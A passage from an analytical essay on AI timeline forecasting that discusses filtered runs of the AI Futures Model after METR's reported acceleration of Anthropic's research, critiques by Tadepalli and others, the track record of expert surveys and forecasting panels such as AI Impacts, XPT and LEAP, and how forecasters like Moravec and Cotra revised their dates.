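Filtering the runs this way is Bayesian updating by rejection. The unfiltered runs represent the prior, because more of them use the parameter values that the forecaster thinks are likely. The filter gives each run a likelihood of 1 if it matches the observation and 0 if it doesn't. The surviving runs represent the posterior, so nobody has to write down a formula for it.

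The method can be checked on the earlier example of a milestone due in month 12 and a target due in month 48, with s = 0.4 and e = 0.3. In 10,000 simulated runs, the milestone arrives within half a month of month 18 in about 320. Half of those reach the target by about month 65, the median that the formula gave. With only 320 runs, the simulated median would typically be off by about a month. Accepting a wider range of arrival dates would keep more runs but match the observation less closely.

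In the surviving runs of the AI Futures Model, the median date for SAR was February 2027, three months after the group published. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR even odds of arriving before 2029. The date was so early partly because the runs that reached 1.7 by November tended to have AIs with good research taste. The simulated AI of September 2026 matched a median human researcher in the median case. An AI like that is closer to being a SAR, and its help with research shortens the remaining distance further.

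The group then also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026. This made the forecasts later, because many of the runs that had passed the first filter were growing faster than the two figures together allow. If AI's extra contribution rose from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubled about every 3.3 months, and at that rate the acceleration would go from 1.7-fold to fivefold in about eight months. Had it risen from 0.1, it would have doubled every 2.1 months, and the same increase in acceleration would take about five and a half months.

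### The simpler extrapolations and the final forecasts

The group compared the filtered model with several simpler methods, most of which leave out any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matching 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Filtered model, also matching 1.2 in May | Later |
| Recent growth in research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation includes uncertainty about parameters |
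| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027, depending on when automation began to matter |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself through software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

All these methods except the filtered model put SAR between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They are only partly independent, since several use data from Anthropic and the straight-line forecast assumes that the recent pace METR measured will last. If that pace was a temporary jump, several of the dates are too early.

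In their final forecasts, all the authors thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. If they had adopted the first filter's output, they would have given SAR a 50% chance of arriving by February. Their forecasts are closer to the simpler extrapolations and allow for error in the filtered model.

### When few runs survive

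They had good reason for caution. A surviving run shows only that the model can produce the observation with some combination of parameters, which may be an unlikely one. If nearly all the runs fail, the cause could lie outside the model. Filtering can't reveal this because it compares runs only with other runs of the same model.

Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in a model that gives a result like METR's a 2% chance. They put the other 20% on a rival model in which AIs help with research earlier, which raises the chance of that result to 20%. After the result, their confidence in the first model falls to 29%. If the first model's runs that match the result give SAR a 90% chance by the end of 2027, and the rival gives it 50%, the combined forecast is 61%. A forecaster who used only the matching runs from the first model would report 90%.

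A filter can also keep runs that match the observed number for the wrong reason. Suppose that in the model, AI can reach a 1.7-fold acceleration by November only if it has excellent research taste, while the real company's AI reached it by writing code and running many more experiments. The AIs in the surviving runs would then have far better research taste than the real ones, and SAR would look much too close. METR did not measure 1.7 by testing research taste, so the level of taste in the surviving runs is inferred from the model's structure.

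There was some other evidence about taste. Halstead had mentioned in August that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks whose results are easy to verify, according to preliminary tests by P-Zero Research. In its September evaluation of the later Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial advance on such tasks but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. For a SAR to arrive by February, AI developers would have to close that gap in about five months.

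Filtering for exactly 1.7 also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose a model has a median acceleration of 1.25 and gives a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and suppose METR's "not surprised" range, converted to AI's share, is an 80% interval of 1.24 to 2.6. If the extra speed and the measurement error are both lognormal, the updated median is about 1.4, so a forecaster with that prior should think the true figure is probably well below 1.7. This correction is too large if METR had already lowered its estimate out of scepticism. A better filter would keep every run but give more weight to runs closer to the estimate.

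The group considered both different parameter values and structural changes to explain what had gone wrong in its model, but it called this work highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One leading candidate was the model's treatment of coding by AIs just short of an AC, which is close to the assumption behind much of the December 2025 revision. If these AIs speed up research more than they do in the model, a 1.7-fold acceleration doesn't require such good research taste, and the filtered date for SAR is too early.

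Halstead had listed other gaps in August. The model did not use research taste as an indicator of when AC would arrive, its data on computing power dated from the previous December, and it did not properly account for a possible backlog of pretraining improvements. For each of these reasons, he expected faster progress than the model showed. Lifland had been more concerned about a shortage of suitable training data, which would slow progress.

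### How much of the acceleration came from AI

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) worked through the steps of this inference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Capabilities depend on training compute as well as methods, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast. She used a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which brought her rough estimate of the labour speed-up to 10. Anthropic's staff had reported a similar figure, about 12, in informal polls.

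Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to doubt this chain. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that faster growth in the computing power used for experiments could explain much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experimental compute. Tadepalli used a model by Greenblatt in which the pace of improvement in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × (experimental compute)^0.45. He calculated that twice the expected experimental compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even if AI helped researchers no more than before.

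*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that Anthropic increased its experimental compute in proportion to the help that AI gave its researchers. Tadepalli thought the company had almost certainly expanded its experiments, because researchers who can code ten ideas at once need more compute to test them. Under the paper's assumption, labour accounts for 55% of the acceleration and compute for 45%. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI. By the same arithmetic as before, AI's own contribution falls from a factor of 1.7 to 1.4, which is much less surprising under the August model.

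Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) summarises two replies that Tadepalli considered. The first is that extra computing power may get more expensive as a company buys more chips or takes them away from training and customers, so Anthropic would have expanded its experiments less. Tadepalli found that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost of extra computing power rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The second is that Anthropic may have been slow to move its computing power around. AI's share would be 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, which he found hard to believe.

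Part of this disagreement is about what it means for AI to cause something. If Anthropic ran more experiments only because AI had made its researchers faster, neither increase would have happened without AI, and one could fairly credit AI with both. The split still matters for a forecast because AI's help can grow with each new model, whereas a company can't keep doubling its experimental compute every few months once it runs short of chips or money.

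Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company divides its computing power. If Anthropic published these figures going back to 2025, outsiders could check whether computing power for experiments had grown as much as Tadepalli assumes.

### Whether researchers are really ten times as fast

Tadepalli also thought that the reported uplift was implausible. He had calculated earlier that researchers would have to work seven times as fast to produce an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.6. On his assumptions, a company in that position would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its AIs. The 98% figure fits a rule that a team must be 49 times as large to work seven times as fast, since one forty-ninth is about 2%. The 91% figure follows from Greenblatt's formula. Tadepalli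 doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

Tadepalli compared these figures with OpenAI's survey, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best AI agents. By his reading, respondents would otherwise use the older GPT-5.2, and losing 30% of the team's compute would be an equivalent sacrifice. Both answers imply that the agents make researchers about 1.3 times as fast. That would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast, though he expected the true effect to be somewhat larger.

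The comparison with GPT-5.2 weakens this argument. OpenAI asked about the gain over an AI that was already useful, while Anthropic's staff were asked how much AI sped up their work. If GPT-5.2 had made researchers 1.5 times as fast, a further factor of 1.3 would bring the total to about 2. METR's randomised pilot also compared a newer model with an older one and found a 1.8-fold speed-up, though only on a single task with a clear score. All of these figures are far below 10, but AI may also help more at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

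Anthropic's polls are even weaker evidence. Staff answered them with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR gave them little weight. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of an earlier Anthropic survey and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the question had been and how long people had spent on it. Tadepalli said he had written a review in eight hours that would have taken him a week without AI, and that he might have been tempted to report a fivefold uplift, although most of his work had not sped up that much.

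### From AI research to everything else

Tadepalli's most important objection applies even if all of METR's findings are correct. The AI Futures Model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more of the same research. People with long timelines often disagree, because they think AIs will need data from other kinds of work, which takes time to collect however good the AIs are at research. METR studied only AI research, so its findings are about equally likely whether or not such a bottleneck exists, and they shouldn't change anyone's opinion about it.

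A forecaster who accepts this should still expect TED-AI sooner, but only by as much as their SAR forecast has moved. Suppose they had forecast SAR for the end of 2028 and TED-AI three years later. If METR's assessment moves their SAR forecast to the end of 2027, their TED-AI forecast moves from the end of 2031 to the end of 2030, as under the fixed-slip rule. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 requires a much shorter interval between the two, and METR's report provides no evidence for one. Tadepalli found this kind of bottleneck plausible but said he had not thought about it enough to argue for it in detail.

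### The evidence from Google DeepMind

Google's Gemini 4 safety report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Google DeepMind should have noticed one if AI were already speeding up research at every leading company. Tadepalli thought the report's results on research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic.

Tadepalli also saw DeepMind's recent success as evidence against the idea that better internal AIs were the main source of progress. If they were, the companies that had them should have pulled further ahead. Instead, DeepMind's public models went from far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI to competitive with them in the six months to November. He acknowledged that DeepMind might still trail in unreleased models. A company that is behind can also catch up by copying others' methods, which would narrow the gap even if AI were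 speeding up the leaders' progress.

The date of the first SAR depends on the fastest company, even if DeepMind has not accelerated at all. A forecaster who trusts METR's assessment should expect that company to be Anthropic or a close rival.

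## How surveys and forecasting panels have fared

Several organisations have published surveys asking large groups of people when AI would reach various milestones. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. One organisation has also asked the same people the same question twice.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist, assuming nothing seriously disrupts science. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

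| Survey | Respondents | Date by which HLMI is 50% likely | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the year by which surveyed researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys. AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and described advanced AI as "sooner than we thought" in the full title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

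Each survey had different respondents, so the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 does not show that a typical researcher's forecast moved by 13 years. AI Impacts recruited from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022. Suppose researchers in one part of the field expect HLMI in 2050 on average and those in another expect it in 2070. If the first group grows from 40% to 70% of the sample, the average date moves from 2062 to 2056 without anyone changing their mind. The questions were mostly identical, so wording is unlikely to explain the shift. Some of it probably did come from researchers revising their views after ChatGPT, but the surveys can't show how much.

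Question wording affects the forecasts more than anything that happened between the surveys. AI Impacts asked some participants about the "full automation of labor", which requires that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An AI that met the definition of HLMI should also be able to do this. Yet the 50% date for full automation was 2116 in the 2023 survey, 69 years after the date for HLMI, and 2164 in the 2022 survey. The project also varies whether it asks for the year in which a milestone reaches a given probability or the probability that it happens by a given year.

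A survey's overall forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts have to fit a curve to the few dates and probabilities each person gives, then combine everyone's curves, and that both steps involve judgement. If three researchers give HLMI an 80%, a 50% and a 5% chance of arriving by 2045, the middle researcher's median date is 2045. The average probability by then is only 45%, so an analyst who averages the curves will report a median date later than 2045.

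The surveys also asked about narrower, nearer-term milestones. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 answers in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. By his count, the experts had expected nine of the milestones to happen by March 2023, and ten had. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.21. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The experts would have scored worse if they had predicted that everything would take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or come 1.5 times as fast (0.29).

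Until early 2023, AI progress therefore roughly matched the pace that researchers had expected in 2016. Under the shared-pace model, this gave them little reason to revise their later dates, but the date for HLMI moved 13 years a few months afterwards. If individual researchers did change their minds, they were probably responding to what the new chatbots could do rather than to a count of milestones.

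### Contests from before ChatGPT

In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, on which the best AI then scored about 7%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for 2022 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 figure was so high, but assumed the forecasters knew better than he did.

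By the end of June 2022, a Google model had scored 50.3%, so nearly all of the predicted four-year gain came in the first year. Two of the four results that year fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Steinhardt (2022) discussed what people should and shouldn't conclude from this in a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising*.

He entered the second round himself, forecasting results on MATH and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. His *AI forecasting two years in* reports that he and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were well calibrated for June 2023, while the forecasters he had commissioned again expected too little progress on MMLU. He made his forecasts after seeing the first round's results, whereas theirs dated from 2021, so the comparison reflects how recent the forecasts were as much as how skilled the forecasters were.

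The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants were experts in particular fields and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to advances that AI later made.

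| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

For the gold medal, the superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

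Better language models caused all four outcomes, so the table is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would give the combination a 1-in-32,000 chance and the experts' would give it a 1-in-500 chance, a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts. If the outcomes were so closely linked that a gold medal guaranteed the other three, the combined chances would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the ratio would be less than 4. The true ratio is somewhere between the two.

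The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends.

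*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* reports median dates for advanced AI of 2060 among about 33 superforecasters and 2046 among about 24 experts. The benchmark results fit the experts' view of short-term progress better, but may be weak evidence about which group is right on the later date. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks.

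Forecasters were sometimes inaccurate without consistently underestimating the pace of AI progress. In 2023, Open Philanthropy reviewed a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, found that the crowd had barely beaten chance, and saw no clear pattern in the biggest misses.

### Forecasts for 2025 from people who expected rapid progress

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts of AI progress by the end of 2025 from 421 people. Most of them came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts with the results.

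| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
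| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters did much better than the earlier groups, though they had some help on FrontierMath because OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model while the survey was open. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 were at least as accurate as those who expected it sooner, so the results give little reason to think that people with short timelines understand AI better. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is far off if they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

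The largest error was on revenue. Part of it came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low.

### LEAP and the surprises of 2026

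In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

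| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% shortly after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours, published in May 2026 |
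| Share of work done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel, but AI still reached that level more than three years earlier than he expected. The AI Digest group had been much closer eight months before, when it predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026, which he thought might prove too high.

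Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. Scores from before and after the update are therefore not strictly comparable, and part of the rise to 94% may come from the corrections.

For LiveCodeBench Pro, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* used the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on problems from one quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026, which is about two problems. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% for the end of 2025, presumably on a different set of problems. AI was clearly ahead of the forecast, but 15 problems are too few to measure the gap precisely.

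The time-horizon forecast shows more clearly how the panellists went wrong. When they answered in April and May 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Their forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December implied a doubling time of about seven months, the average since 2019. But horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024, and at that pace they would have reached 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

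The median expert was even more cautious about later dates, giving an 80% horizon of eight hours a 50% chance by 2030. The superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. If horizons were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, they would reach eight hours in September 2027. Reaching eight hours in 2030 would mean each doubling took well over two years. The expert medians combine many people's answers, so perhaps no individual expert made both forecasts, but the experts as a group predicted a sharp slowdown.

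### Whether the panellists changed their minds

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can measure how individuals revise their answers, which the AI Impacts surveys can't. The spring 2026 survey was the first to repeat a question from LEAP's initial survey. Respondents rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture.

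The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took both surveys, nine months apart. The experts' average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07. Across participants, 74% stayed within one point of their original answer, 15% went higher and 11% went lower.

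After a run of early benchmark results, the average revision was in the expected direction but small. One in nine participants revised toward AI mattering less, though they are unlikely to have seen strong evidence for that in those months. Some people probably gave different answers simply because they were answering a difficult question a second time, so some of the movement toward AI mattering more was probably noise too.

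The repeated question was about AI's importance, so it doesn't show how far the panellists moved any date. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the median to about 2057. On the same assumption that it happens before 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2047, three years earlier than the experts', although superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts in the 2022 tournament.

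The panellists also had little time to react to the 3.1-hour horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model, which METR published on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. The institute could learn much more by asking the same question about the AGI date again.

The wording of an earlier LEAP question led the institute to misreport a forecast. Panellists read three scenarios for AI in 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match for events. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance that it would happen. But a panellist certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its white paper and *Introducing LEAP* after a reader noticed the mistake.

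### Mathematics arrives decades early

The largest miss was on unsolved mathematical problems. VentureBeat reported that researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In the December 2024 survey, the median was about 2054, slightly later than before, during a year of rapid progress.

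LEAP's experts were less pessimistic in 2025, but still thought an early solution unlikely. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

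In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at a cost of around $10 million, and proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to check the whole proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, according to 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026). In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

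A forecaster who thought in December 2024 that such a proof had the same chance of arriving every year, with a median of 2054, would have given only a 4% chance of one by September 2026. In between, AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 and scored 40% on FrontierMath at the end of that year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But someone who had revised their forecast after each of these results would have been much less surprised in September.

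The announcement of a solution may not settle a forecast. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not plan to seek the prize. A question about whether the Clay institute would award a prize for an AI's solution remains open, even though the question of whether AI would solve a Millennium problem has been answered.

The maths results also show why the proportional-slip rule is unreliable after an extreme surprise. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected a solution to take 27 years, and it took about three. Shortening their 24-year forecast for HLMI by the same proportion would put its arrival in the first half of 2026, but HLMI had not arrived by then.

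The respondents' answers are little help in choosing a better correction. Their aggregate forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but about 2050 for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, even though an AI that was better than people at every task should also be better at mathematics. Different subsets of respondents answered different questions, which may explain some of the inconsistency, and people may also imagine a specific feat more concretely than a general ability. In any case, the survey did not treat mathematics as a step that would come before HLMI.

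The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought people should revise their views substantially anyway. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalled that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to worry. He criticised people who keep replacing such tests with harder ones after AI passes them. His argument is strongest against people who committed to the test in advance. For others, the size of the revision depends on how much they think success in mathematics shows about other abilities.

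### What did not come early

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd reports no large effect so far. In March 2025 he wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. The $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning by July 2026 is only about a third of one per cent of American GDP.

However, forecasters who predict no change in a slow-moving quantity are usually right. In the persuasion tournament, a rule that nothing would change did at least as well as individual participants. An accurate forecast of employment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how well the same person can predict the year in which AI begins to affect it. LEAP's experts expect modest effects for some time. Their median forecasts were that AI would assist 18% of work hours in 2030, and that recent entrants would make up about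 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies in 2040, the same share as in 2025.

AI was also slow to get good at running things in the real world. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, a podcast episode from July, Rob Wiblin described experiments in which AI managed vending machines, events, a café and a shop. He thought AI still had trouble with such complex tasks, and that the difference between clean and messy work was one of the largest open questions in forecasting AGI.

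### Whether the misses share a cause

Todd identified two mistakes in his early forecasts. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a result halfway between the old and new trends. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large on a logarithmic scale as one from 10% to 20%.

How much progress on FrontierMath has accelerated depends on the scale used. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in the 13 months to the end of 2025, or about three percentage points a month. It then rose to 94% in about nine months, or six points a month, which looks like a doubling of the pace. Log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), treat the two ends of the range alike, whereas a purely logarithmic scale stops working as scores approach 100%. In log odds, the score rose by 0.27 a month in the first period and 0.35 in the second, an acceleration of less than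 a third. A forecaster who extended the first period's monthly gain in percentage points would have predicted about 67% for September 2026.

This mistake can't explain every miss. People who forecast revenue usually thought in multiples but chose multiples that were too small. LEAP's time-horizon forecast is consistent with exponential growth continuing at the old rate. Nobody had a curve to extrapolate for the Millennium problems. On SWE-bench Verified, the AI Digest group predicted too much progress. Forecasters who missed on time horizons, revenue and several benchmarks seem to have expected fast recent growth to slow down. Wiblin notes that people repeatedly predicted that AI progress was about to stall, while the Epoch Capabilities Index rose two to three times as fast after September 2024 as before.

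Misses that share a cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. If a forecaster missed on ten different measures because they expected a slowdown in all of them, the misses are mostly evidence against that one expectation.

The choice of questions also favours milestones arriving earlier than predicted. People write benchmarks for tasks that AIs fail at but might soon learn, and a score that starts at 2% has far more room to rise than to fall. Developers then try to raise their scores on the best-known benchmarks. Surveys seldom ask about things that nobody expects to change.

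Scoring forecasts before they are due creates another bias. By 2026, a milestone forecast for 2054 may already have arrived, which shows the forecast was too late, but nobody can yet show that such a forecast was too early. Suppose a survey includes 40 independent milestones, each with a median 30 years away and the same chance of arriving every year, and the forecasts are all calibrated. About two of the milestones should still arrive within two years. Anyone who scored the survey then would find two forecasts that were at least 28 years too late and 38 that were not yet due.

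This bias doesn't apply to forecasts with short deadlines, because their milestones can turn out late as well as early. LEAP's forecasts for the end of 2026 are therefore a fairer test than the 2054 date, although several have counted as misses before the deadline because AI had already exceeded them. A forecaster should give the most weight to questions chosen in advance and scored on a fixed date, whatever the result. The AI Digest survey comes closest to that standard. Its forecasters were nearly right on FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, and too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue.

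## How individual forecasters and AI companies revised their dates

Surveys record what a group thought at one moment, but seldom why anyone changed their mind. Individual forecasters often give their reasons, so readers can work out which rule they followed when revising their dates and whether the news justified the change. AI companies also publish dates, but it isn't always clear whether these are forecasts.

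### Moravec's thirty-year revision

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would reach human level by 2010. In *Robot* (1999), he changed the date to 2040. The first date was still 11 years away, so neither slip rule explains why the remaining wait grew to 41 years.

The date he gave in 1988 was when he expected a supercomputer to match the brain's computing power, which he put at 10 trillion operations a second. He later raised that estimate tenfold, but computers were improving so quickly that this added only about five years to his forecast. Most of the revision came later in the timeline, where he allowed several decades for robots to become more capable in stages. Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second soon after 2000, so his hardware forecast was good, but human-level machines needed more than hardware.

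### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", also started from the brain, but it separated the assumptions so that readers could check each one. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing power it would take to train such a system, using comparisons that ranged from the computation in a human lifetime to that in all of evolution. She then forecast when somebody could afford that much, based on how much companies would spend, how cheap hardware would become and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed. Her median forecast was about 2050.

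In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now required less of an AI for it to count as transformative, because she thought one that could do most AI research would soon lead to everything else. She had also seen some surprisingly fast progress.

Scott Alexander checked the inputs to Cotra's report in a 2026 retrospective on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The forecasts for spending and hardware had been close, but Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the actual one.

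An invented example shows why it matters which input was wrong. Suppose a forecaster assumes at the start of 2020 that spending and hardware together will multiply computing power by 2.75 a year until 2030, after which spending will stop growing and hardware alone will add 30% a year. The forecaster also assumes that algorithms will improve by 30% a year, and so expects AI to reach the required level in 2050. At the start of 2025, spending and hardware are on schedule, but algorithms have been improving by 200% a year, so progress has already reached the level forecast for 2028.

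| Response in 2025 | New date |
|---|---|
| Hold the date, because two of the three inputs are on schedule | 2050 |
| Fixed slip | Late 2046 |
| Proportional slip | Early 2038 |
| Correct the rate for algorithms and recalculate | Mid-2031 |

The proportional-slip rule assumes that progress will stay at 1.66 times the planned pace, as it was from 2020 to 2025. But in the plan, most early progress came from spending. Once spending stops growing, algorithms matter more, and progress runs at 2.6 times the planned pace. To foresee this change, a forecaster has to know which input was wrong.

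The recalculated date still depends on algorithms continuing to improve at the new rate and on the original estimate of the computing power required. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher, the target would arrive about five years later, compared with 13 years later under the original plan.

### Greenblatt's revisions in 2025 and 2026

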